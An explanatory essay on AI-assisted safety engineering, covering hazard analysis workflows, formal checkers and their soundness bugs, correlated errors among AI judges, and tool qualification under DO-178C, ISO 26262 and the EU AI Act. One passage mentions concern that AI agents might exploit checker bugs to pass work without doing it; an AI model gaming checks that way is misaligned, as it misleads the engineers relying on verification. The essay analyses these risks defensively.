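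A tool should also state the scope of its search, including any limits in its instructions. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT there were "no more dangerous events" besides the ones they had described. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT raised other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. An engineer who reads only the finished analysis can't tell whether the model considered freezing and rejected it or was told to ignore it. The tool could print that instruction at the top of the analysis.

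A safety analysis can also miss hazards because of limits in its source data. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates scenarios from voluntary incident reports. People can report only what they noticed and survived, so catastrophic events are under-represented. The system also leaves out the data fields for events involving more than one aircraft. An engineer who knew this would look elsewhere for mid-air collisions, but nothing in a list of well-sourced single-aircraft scenarios would indicate the omission.

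Lists of unused inputs, already useful for finding skipped requirements, could also catch the omissions in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Each driving situation in the benchmark has named fields, such as weather, visibility and road layout, so software could flag for the engineer any hazard description that omits the poor visibility listed in its input. It would not catch a description that mentions the poor visibility but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

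All these disclosures compare the analysis with an existing grid, set of categories or folder of documents, so they can't reveal a hazard that is missing from all three. They can also add to scope framing, because an engineer who reads that the tool searched for four kinds of shared cause may not think of a fifth.

### When the order of work matters more

Somebody has to think of the hazards that are on nobody's list, and the tool can best help by not showing its own list too soon. It could first show the engineer the scope, the documents it has and the documents it lacks. The engineer would then record the hazards they can think of before the tool reveals its list and marks the differences. An engineer who sketches the brake tree from scratch has to ask where the two pedal sensors get their power, whereas one who reviews the finished AND gate can approve it without asking.

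The overlap between independent lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the engineer finds 40 hazards and the tool finds 30, of which 24 are on both lists. The engineer has found 24 of the tool's 30, or 80%. If the engineer also found 80% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing.

This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a hazard more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists will tend to contain the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number missing is probably higher. If neither the engineer nor the tool has the wiring diagram, the shared connector won't affect the estimate. AI-first review doesn't allow even this rough estimate, because the engineer's list is no longer independent of the tool's.

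Having engineers do every part of the analysis separately from the AI would be expensive and isn't necessary. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) notes that some AI approaches split a safety analysis into smaller tasks, so a company can choose whether the engineer or the AI goes first on each one. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' workflow, engineers define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure before the model generates anything. The model then works through the combinations, and an engineer removes the incorrect ones and adds others.

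It seems sensible for the engineer to go first in deciding what could go wrong, and for the AI to go first in filling in the grid's 80 cells. Deciding what could go wrong is open-ended, so omissions are hardest to see there, and they affect everything that follows. Filling in the cells is tedious, but gaps are visible, so letting the AI go first is less risky. An engineer could still fill in the cells for a few of the most dangerous commands before looking at the AI's version. If the AI's cells for those commands lack something the engineer found, the rest of the grid needs a more careful search.

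The engineer's own first search also needs protected time. Siddique mentions that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. A manager who builds that saving into the project plan before anyone has tried the tool will probably take the time from this search. Someone must still review the AI's draft, and a search that finds nothing new looks like wasted work.

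## When can an independent check take the place of an explanation?

Some engineering work has a clearer standard than hazard analysis. If an AI tool designs a bracket, software can measure the holes and compare them with the required dimensions. As long as the measurements are accurate and the requirements are correct, the engineer doesn't need to know why the tool put each hole where it did.

Tan makes this argument precise. A formalization is a requirement rewritten so that a computer can check it, and a checker is sound if it never accepts an artifact that fails the formalization. Any artifact that a sound checker accepts therefore satisfies the formalization, however the AI made it. A poor tool still wastes time, because the checker keeps rejecting its artifacts.

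The engineer cares about the original requirement, so the argument needs three premises:

- The formalization captures the requirement.
- The checker is sound.
- The inputs are valid, such as the right loads in the right units.

### Passing the check and failing the need

Suppose the brake controller must warn the driver when it loses the pedal signal. An engineer formalizes this as "whenever the software raises the fault flag, the warning lamp lights within two seconds". An AI tool writes code that raises the flag when the two pedal sensors disagree, and a checker proves that the code meets the formal requirement. If the connector shared by both sensors then fails, both read zero. Because the readings agree, the software doesn't raise the flag and the lamp doesn't light.

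The checker worked correctly, but the formalization covers only what happens after the code raises the flag, not when it should raise it. A one-line explanation of when the code raises the flag might have helped more than the proof here, because an engineer reading it could have asked what happens if both sensors fail together.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built a similar trap in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so 6 − 20 came out as zero and 3 + 3 counted as a solution for 20. The proof passed six checks, although 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all but one of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

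A formalization that is too strict is easier to notice than one that is too loose. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros. That makes the statement false, so nobody could prove it in Lean. Similarly, somebody complains when a checker rejects good parts because its formalization is too strict, but nobody notices when a loose one lets bad parts pass.

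Tan gives a formula for the cost of a loose formalization. For a sound checker, the change in the share of correct results, compared with the company's usual process, is:

change = P × (q − g)

P is the share of outputs the checker accepts, q is the error rate the usual process would have had on those tasks, and g is the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the formalization but not the requirement. The formula assumes that people handle the rejected tasks as well as they did before.

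Suppose the checker accepts 80% of outputs and engineers would have got 5% of those tasks wrong. If g is 2%, the company gains 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 percentage points. If g is 8%, it loses 2.4 points, even though the checker never makes a mistake. Tan admits that g may be impossible to estimate. Companies could easily overstate q, because a checker may accept mostly easy tasks, on which engineers also make few errors.

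Tan is right that approving a formalization doesn't prove that it matches the requirement. A company can reduce the risk of a mismatch by tracing each clause of the requirement, trying test cases and having a second person formalize it independently. The risk can disappear only when the requirement is already formal, as with a published data format.

### Can the checker or its inputs be wrong?

Making a checker sound is hard even when many capable people look for its bugs, as they do with Lean. Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old copy of a second checker, written by a different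 programmer in a different language, also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written days after the disproof appeared, expresses doubt that second checkers are worth the trouble and reports no known case in which one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specializing in cybersecurity had found more kernel bugs and that the second checker had caught all of them. People had gone looking for those bugs, so this doesn't quite supply the missing case, but it does suggest that a second checker is worth running.

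Lean's developers have since gone further. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. By Tan's argument, it doesn't matter who wrote a checker if someone has proved it sound. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so there is also a version in another language, with a different compiler.

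Some people worried that AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of doing the work. Breitner, the creator of con-leche, had not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being asked (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Engineering checkers probably get much less scrutiny than Lean does, and many have only tests to support them.

A failure of the third premise is harder to notice, because a program that compares a stress with its limit can run without error on the wrong load. Tan's guarantees apply only to inputs that meet the declared conditions, and someone else has to make sure that the earlier steps delivered such inputs.

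### Six arrangements for using AI

The premises hold for only some tasks, so Tan divides a project into small units of work and chooses an arrangement for each.

| Arrangement | How a result gets through | What the arrangement guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic admission | A program checks the AI's output against the formalization | The output satisfies the formalization, if the checker is sound |
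| Statistical admission | The output scores above a threshold set on examples with known answers | A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs, for one kind of task and one tool version |
| Human judgment with AI advice | An authorized person produces the result, and AI material stays labeled as advice | A named person made the decision |
| Human adjudication of AI work | An authorized person accepts the AI's draft, perhaps after changing it | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance |
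| Retained conventional tool | Established software does the job | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
| No AI | Usually, people do the job | No AI output contributed |

The choice follows a fixed order. If established software already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the company keeps that software. If AI can't contribute or isn't allowed to, people work without it. If AI can help but its output mustn't become the final result, it gives advice. If none of these cases applies, Tan asks whether a sound checker exists or, failing that, a calibrated statistical threshold. If neither exists, a person has to approve the AI's draft.

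This seems better than having a person review every AI output, since a program measures hole positions more reliably than a tired engineer. But the six aren't ranked from worst to best. Human approval guarantees only who made the decision, and that person may be wrong, as Tan acknowledges. Statistical admission will rarely suit one-off designs, because supporting even a 1% error rate takes hundreds of comparable trials.

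### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The segment was 2.4 meters long and made of aluminum, with four holes and three stiffeners. It was clamped at one end and loaded at the other. Before starting, Tan fixed the criteria and tools and divided the work into 17 units:

- One used deterministic admission, for the program that creates the CAD geometry.
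- Six used conventional tools, for jobs such as calculating the stresses.
- Four were AI drafts or AI-made geometry that needed Tan's approval.
- Six were judgments that Tan made with AI advice.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to a reference program that already met the specification. The checker ran the program, reopened the geometry file in a fresh process and made 23 checks, including measuring hole positions to within a thousandth of a millimeter. The design passed all 23 on the first of three allowed attempts. If all three had failed, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same checker.

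Tan had no proof that the checker was sound, but had tested it on 32 cases. The geometry was deliberately wrong in 15 of these, for instance with a hole 1 mm out of place or a file in millimeters instead of meters, and the checker rejected all 15.

Conventional software then calculated the stresses with the finite-element method, which divides a part into a mesh of small pieces and solves for all of them together. Smaller pieces should give a more accurate answer, so engineers refine the mesh until the answer stops changing much. Tan's rule allowed the stress to change by at most 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 pieces and a fine one of 47,046.

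In the flanges, the strips along the edges of the beam, the highest stress that counted rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals with the finer mesh, a change of 25.9% relative to the fine-mesh value. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16.4%. The higher flange figure was only 53% of the 469 megapascals allowed, but a stress that is still rising as the mesh gets finer could rise further. The evaluation software returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, which went to engineering judgment instead of passing. Buckling passed with a calculated factor of about 4.8, against a required 1.5, and the factor barely changed between meshes.

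The stress rule excluded the clamped end, where Tan had expected a misleading peak, but made no allowance for one at the opposite end. The highest remaining stress appeared there, at a corner where the model applies the load. After recording the verdicts, Tan looked at the flange away from both ends and found that the stress there changed by only about 0.2%. Narrowing the criterion to that region would have allowed Tan to report a pass for the flange, but Tan left it unchanged and would treat any better rule as a new version for a future run.

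The study supports fixing the rules in advance more strongly than it supports AI-written CAD, because the part had only six flat faces and one accepted program from a single run doesn't show how often Claude would succeed. Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria and made the judgments, with no independent reviewer. AI also proposed the original dimensions and helped draft the acceptance criteria, so the specification was less independent of AI than a reader might assume from the 23 checks. Tan doesn't claim that the study certifies the part, proves it structurally safe or shows that the method saves time. Referring the stress criteria to judgment didn't establish whether the spar was strong enough.

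### Leaving the calculation to conventional tools

It is usually safer for an AI tool to write the input for a stress solver than to estimate the stress itself. The solver has a record of tests and gives the same answer every time for the same input. The engineer can then focus on checking whether the input describes the right problem.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this division. AI models propose actions, a rules engine checks the important ones against hard limits, and established physics software provides the final check. On aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, the share of airflow simulations that converged rose from under 1% to 74% of 100 single attempts. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that makes GURU, so an independent test would be welcome. Convergence also means only that the calculation settled on an answer.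 But the 26 failures were visible, which they would not have been if an AI model had predicted the airflow directly.

A correct tool can still return a wrong answer if the problem is set up incorrectly. In the earlier stopping-distance calculation, if an AI tool entered 100 km/h as 100 instead of converting it to meters per second, a working calculator would return a deceleration of 500 m/s² instead of 38.6. Tan separates a solver's correctness from the adequacy of the engineering model, which includes the loads, the supports and the simplifications. Keeping the conventional solver addresses only the solver's correctness. Formal tool qualification, where a standard requires it, wouldn't establish that the model is adequate either.

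### Seventeen million lines

Mathematicians already depend on proofs that nobody can read in full. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that it came without a paper. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. One person reading 500 lines an hour full-time would need about 17 years to finish. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker verified the proof in less than 28 minutes.

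The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code compiled and proved that exact statement, and that several checkers accepted the proof. Only the first check required people to read any mathematics, and experts had already vetted that short statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.

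Engineers would love to read one page of requirements and leave the rest to a checker, but those requirements may have had little scrutiny. Mathematicians have agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for generations, but an engineering requirement may be a month old, and perhaps four people have read it carefully. Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to write, but that doesn't solve this problem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that one famous proof took about 20 work-years to formalize and ran to 500,000 lines, whereas AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

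Even in mathematics, the statement can be too long to check easily. According to Xena, the formal statement of one theorem about symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. OpenAI released 290 AI-written papers with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. Readers could make the same assumption about a requirement labelled "verified" unless the label links to the exact statement that the software verified.

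A formal check also doesn't confirm the explanation that comes with the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can produce a different proof that Lean accepts. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof is valid, but it is no evidence for the written argument. Similarly, a bracket can pass every measurement even if the tool's explanation of why it is strong enough is nonsense.

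### Why a second AI model is a weak check

When no program can check an AI model's work, companies may want to ask another model to check it. The second model's agreement is better evidence if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. *Pramana* (2026), which cites their study, reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

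Shared errors make a second opinion less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each get 10% of safety ratings wrong, and each case has three possible wrong ratings. If their errors were independent and random, only about 0.4% of the ratings they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same rating 60% of the time. They then agree on the right rating in 85% of cases and on a wrong one in 3%, so about 3.4% of the agreed ratings are wrong. The second model still helps, but the error rate among agreed ratings is about eight times what it would be if the errors were independent.

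Adding more models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a more sensible use of a panel, in which software sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against source material. Tan would let agreement count toward a statistical threshold, but only after someone had compared it with known correct answers.

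### What the engineer still needs to see

When a check replaces an explanation, the engineer still needs the specification, but not the AI's account of its choices. The specification should be readable by the engineer and include its version and the name of whoever approved it. For the brake controller, the tool could show the rule about the flag and the lamp beside the original requirement, with one or two examples of situations in which the rule doesn't apply, such as a dead connector.

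The tool should also list the parts of the requirement that no check covers, and who is responsible for them. Tan warns that when a reviewer looks only at what the checker leaves out, anything missing from both lists goes unchecked. For a bracket, the program might check the dimensions and the engineer might check the strength, while neither considers whether a mechanic can reach the bolts.

For the same reason, the engineer needs to know what the checker measured and to what tolerance, which inputs it did not check, and whether its soundness is supported by a proof or by 32 test cases. The engineer also needs a list of the checks, because "passed 23 checks" is not much use without one.

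Finally, the tool should show what happens after a failure, including how many attempts the AI had. Suppose a task is beyond the AI's ability, but 2% of its attempts pass the check because of a gap in the formalization. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a bad part gets through is about 6% with Tan's limit of three attempts and about 87% with 100. The engineer would see the same green check mark in either case. An unresolved result, like the spar's stress criteria, also needs its own label, because a display with only "pass" and "fail" would force somebody to pick one.

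## Who answers for an AI-assisted result, and what must be disclosed and recorded?

Even when a checker has accepted a part, an engineer still has to sign the drawing or analysis. The signature identifies the person and company who will have to explain the result to a regulator, customer or court if the part breaks in service. Neither a checker nor an AI tool can take over that role. An AI tool has no license to lose and no money to pay damages, and the model behind a draft may no longer exist when an investigator asks about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) calls traceability and accountability "non-negotiable" in a field whose mistakes have physical effects.

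Ji doesn't think AI changes this arrangement much. Safety-critical industries already let engineers use tools whose internal workings nobody has certified, as long as qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. Under Ji's rules, the model only assists, and a named person makes every statement that enters the engineering record. These rules are sensible, but they can be unfair to the person named. An engineer who gets two hours to approve a fault tree with 240 boxes can't check it properly, and a company that sets such a schedule should answer for the result too.

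### What an engineer needs to know before signing

Before signing the brake controller's fault tree, the engineer needs to know which boxes the AI drafted, which documents and model version it used, and who checked each box. Ji adds that this information has to last. Every AI contribution should be distinguishable from human work, carry a status such as "AI-proposed", and go through a defined review before it joins the official record. Otherwise errors can build up. If the brake tool guessed the 1 in 10,000 failure rate for a pedal sensor, and the label disappeared when somebody saved the tree in the company's database, the next project's AI tool could retrieve the guess as an established value and cite the old fault tree as its source.

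A single "AI-drafted" label on the cover is too vague, and it is hard to say who wrote a sentence that an engineer has half rewritten. The simplest solution is probably to keep the original AI draft and every later change, so that nobody has to estimate what percentage the AI wrote.

### Why two identical tables can deserve different weight

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a table of the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Siddique points out that two FMEAs can look identical to a safety assessor but deserve different weight.

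For example, two companies might submit identical 120-row tables. At the first, two engineers spent a week writing 100 rows, and an AI tool then suggested the other 20. At the second, the AI drafted all 120, and a reviewer tidied the wording in three hours, or 90 seconds a row. An assessor samples 20 rows from each table and finds them all correct. If the two products are the same, they are equally safe. But the assessor also has to judge whether any rows are missing, and only the first company's engineers spent much time looking for them.

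The assessor can't learn this from the tables, so the companies have to record it. For the brake controller, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What the assessor can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each box | 150 drafted by AI, 60 drafted by AI and then changed, 30 added by engineers | How much people contributed |
| Inputs | Requirements, revision F; no wiring diagram | What the tool couldn't have known |
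| Configuration | Model version, instructions, settings and date | Whether earlier tests of the tool apply |
| Order of work | Engineer listed causes for six hours before opening the AI draft | Whether anyone searched independently |
| Checks | Names, dates, time spent and errors found | Whether the review was realistic |
| Rejected and open items | 14 AI boxes removed; shared power supply still open | Whether reviewers ever disagreed with the tool |

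Siddique suggests that assessors ask three questions: how the people and the AI divided each activity, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and where the safety claims came from. Assessors can use the record to answer the questions about the division of work and the origin of the claims. Nobody can yet say whether the AI is good enough, but an assessor could get some idea by listing the failures of two or three parts without looking at the table, then comparing the list with it.

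A complete record can still be poor evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, distinguishes between having evidence and having enough of it. Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that the evidence must support the particular objective, hold up under review by someone who did not produce it, and agree with related records. A log with "reviewed" beside all 240 boxes would not meet those requirements by itself.

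### How aviation qualifies a tool

Tool qualification is the process of getting a software tool accepted for a defined use under a safety standard. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify any tool whose output it relies on without full manual verification (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool.

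The required tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on the harm the tool could do to the software and on how dangerous a failure of that software would be. DO-178C grades software from A, whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, whose failure has no effect on safety.

| What the tool does | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
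| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks work, and the company drops other checks or development steps because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks work, with no such further reduction | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI tool that wrote level A flight-control code would need qualification at TQL-1 if nobody verified the code. The supplier would have to document the tool's development about as thoroughly as the flight software's, with requirements traced down to the code. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a large language model, whose behavior comes from training. The realistic alternative is to verify the generated code as fully as human-written code, in which case the tool needs no qualification.

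The EU's aviation safety agency takes the same approach in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". A company that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

The bottom row of the table is less reassuring, because an AI reviewer could need only TQL-5, even for level A software. At TQL-5, the company has to show that the tool does its stated job but needs little evidence about how the supplier built it. That is reasonable for a program that measures test coverage the same way every time. But an AI reviewer may miss a flaw it caught the day before, so passing a fixed set of tests once is much weaker evidence that it does its job.

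### The ISO 26262 case for an AI code generator

ISO 26262, the car standard, uses a different method. According to a blog post by the chipmaker Renesas, a company works out a tool confidence level (TCL) from the tool's impact (TI) and the chance of detecting its errors (TD). The impact is TI1 if a tool malfunction could neither introduce a safety-related error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it could do either. Detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases.

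| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, the recommended qualification methods depend on the TCL and the product's safety level.

An AI tool that writes C code for a brake controller at safety level D has an impact of TI2 however good it is, because a wrong line could end up in the car. At one company, a separate team writes tests from the requirements without seeing the generated code, a conventional program scans the code for known kinds of fault, and an engineer reviews every function. The company can therefore make a good case for TD1. Together with TI2, that gives TCL1, so the company can use the tool without qualifying it.

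Another company uses the same AI tool and differs only in the checks that follow it. There, the tool also writes the tests, and a reviewer skims the code once the tests have passed. These checks are rated TD3, so the result is TCL3. For a level D product, the standard then most strongly recommends validating the tool itself or using a tool developed under a safety standard. Both are difficult with a large language model.

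An invented example shows how much the checks matter. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 functions, 40 of them faulty. At the first company, the tests catch 95% of the faults and the reviewers catch 80% of the rest, which leaves 40 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.4 faulty functions on average. At the second, the tests share the tool's misreadings and catch only 50%, and the reviewers catch 20% of the rest, which leaves 40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for TD1, TD2 and TD3, so a company has to argue for its rating. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about it.

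Current AI tools make it easy to overrate these checks. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic, 2026) describes a tool chain that turns a small set of specifications into code for cars. Along the way, it generates architectures, behavior models and test cases, which Petrovic presents as checkpoints. These checkpoints are useful because an engineer could spot a misread requirement in the architecture before any code exists. But if the misreading also gets into the test cases, the faulty code will pass them. Petrovic's validation included a complete vehicle test bench, which might expose some of these faults, but a company using such a chain should still have people write some of the tests.

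Good scores from a conventional checker can mislead too. In *Generation and Verification*, AI-generated C code scored better than production code written by engineers. The researchers attributed this to what the checkers reward rather than to better code. A checker that looks for forbidden coding patterns can give full marks to a function that avoids those patterns but behaves incorrectly, so a good score isn't enough evidence for TD1.

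### Credit for detection instead of explanation

A tool's explanations don't by themselves change its TI or TD. Two code generators with the same downstream checks get the same TCL, even if one links every line to a requirement and the other provides no explanation. An explanation counts only if it helps people catch more errors, and the company has to show that it does.

This seems right in principle, since an explanation can also persuade reviewers to accept wrong code. But a company usually bases its TD rating on a description of its process, and the description can stay the same while the reviewing gets worse. If reviewers come to over-rely on a tool that is usually right, their reviews no longer justify the rating. In the first company, two faults get past the tests on average. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 20% after a year of mostly good code, 1.6 faults would get through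 instead of 0.4, but the file would still show TD1 and TCL1.

A company could test for this by planting errors. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors in spring and 25 of 50 in autumn, the company should revise the TD rating. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the trend is more informative than the percentage caught. Reviewers may dislike the exercise, but it directly measures how well they catch errors, which is what the company is claiming credit for.

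### When the tool or its setting changes

A qualification covers a particular tool in a particular setting. Zietsman summarizes three cases under DO-330:

- Nothing has changed, including the version, the operating environment and the requirements on the tool. The company can reuse the qualification.
- Only the operating environment has changed. The company can reuse the qualification if it demonstrates that the new environment is equivalent and the requirements on the tool still apply.
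- The tool has changed. The company has to requalify it, after an analysis of which earlier evidence is still valid.

Whether a change affects the link between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives matters more than its size. A new icon doesn't affect that link, but one new sentence in a hidden instruction might. The company has the burden of proof, so an unexplained change counts against continued use of the tool.

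Hosted AI models fit these rules badly because the supplier can change them at any time, sometimes without notice. Even with good notice, requalification may take too long. If the supplier replaces the model every eight weeks and requalification takes six, the company has a qualified tool for only two weeks out of every eight.

The company could ask the supplier to keep one version fixed, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Either option makes requalification much less frequent, but the model will become outdated, and the supplier will eventually withdraw a hosted version. An aircraft can stay in service for decades, so the company should also save the outputs instead of expecting to regenerate them.

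Full verification is more robust because the argument then depends more on the checks than on the model. An update can still weaken it, since the existing tests may catch fewer of the new model's errors. The company should therefore rerun its planted-error checks and test cases after each update, even if it never had to qualify the tool.

### The new guidance is still unfinished

ISO and IEC are writing a technical specification, TS 22440, on functional safety and AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. AI-based engineering tools belong in the last group.

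Annex C of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 covers classifying and qualifying AI tools, but a company can't treat it as settled. In June 2026, workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft. The comment period for a companion part with worked examples had closed on April 11, according to the Serbian standards body's page, *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* (ISS).

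Siddique objects that the committee draft treats an AI output as either correct or incorrect and then addresses whether people can catch the errors. Under that approach, a plausible list that omits a hazard doesn't count as a malfunction. If this description is accurate, the gap is serious, but Siddique's reference gives the document a different title from the one DIN uses, so the final text is worth reading directly.

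EASA's guidance has progressed further, but mostly for AI that flies or directs aircraft. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from 2024, separates two sets of explanations:

- Development and post-operations explainability is for the people who develop or approve a system, and for those who investigate it afterward.
- Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, while they work.

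An engineer who uses an AI drafting tool is partly an end user of the tool and partly a developer of the aircraft. The information meant for end users helps the engineer decide whether to accept a draft. To sign for the draft and defend it five years later, the engineer also needs the information meant for developers, such as versions, test results and logs. The concept paper covers machine learning, leaves large language models for later, and describes itself as not yet definitive guidance.

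In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation, for comment until August 12. Separately, NPA 2025-07, a formal rule proposal from November 2025, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) mentions plans for a second proposal in 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for each domain.

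Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides, lists "AI-based tools" for 2024 to 2027 separately from the rulemaking and the concept paper. Until that work produces results, the most useful EASA statement for users of engineering tools is the short one about independent verification. The industry standard ED-324, expected at the end of 2026 according to ELISA's slides, won't help them much because it covers the development of machine-learning components for aviation systems.

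### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's Article 13 comes close to a general disclosure duty. It applies to high-risk AI systems and requires the provider (roughly, the supplier) to make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the organization using it) to interpret and use its output properly. The instructions have to include:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy the deployer can expect, including how the provider measured it
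- known circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- information that helps explain and interpret outputs, where applicable
- planned changes to the system, and its maintenance and updates
- measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs

Most of this would be useful to the engineer with the brake tool, but the Act probably doesn't entitle them to it. An AI system is high-risk mainly in two situations. In the first, it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess that product. In the second, its use appears on a list that includes hiring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. A tool that drafts a fault tree isn't a component of the car, and drafting fault trees isn't on the list. The Act regulates the component rather than the draft, although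 a bad draft arguably endangers people just as a bad component does.

Article 13 wouldn't apply directly even to AI inside a car or an aircraft, because the Act mostly leaves such products to their own sector's laws. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the part of the Act that contains Article 13.

An engineering tool could still become high-risk because of how a company uses it, since the high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Using an AI tool to score engineers on how quickly they approve drafts might qualify. Companies should therefore keep the review times in an assessor's record out of performance reviews. They should do this even without the legal risk, because engineers who know they are ranked on speed will check less.

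The high-risk duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Makers of general-purpose models already have to give companies that build systems on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. That helps the supplier of the brake tool, but the supplier doesn't have to pass the information on to the engineer. A company that wants the information listed in Article 13 should require it in the purchase contract.

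### Should companies qualify the workflow instead?

Siddique argues that regulators should qualify whole workflows instead of tools. The value of an AI draft depends partly on who searches for hazards first, so testing the tool alone cannot show whether the resulting analysis is good. A workflow qualification would cover the order of work, the time set aside for it, the checks and the records. Siddique also wants standards to distinguish ways of dividing work between people and AI, and to require more documentation for the riskier ones.

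The argument is strong for hazard analysis, but Siddique exaggerates the difference from current practice. ISO 26262's TD rating already depends on what happens after the tool runs, which is why the two companies with the same code generator got different results. The rating doesn't account for how the tool's output affects the people who are supposed to catch its errors. Planting errors and recording the order of work could provide some of this information without a new kind of certificate.

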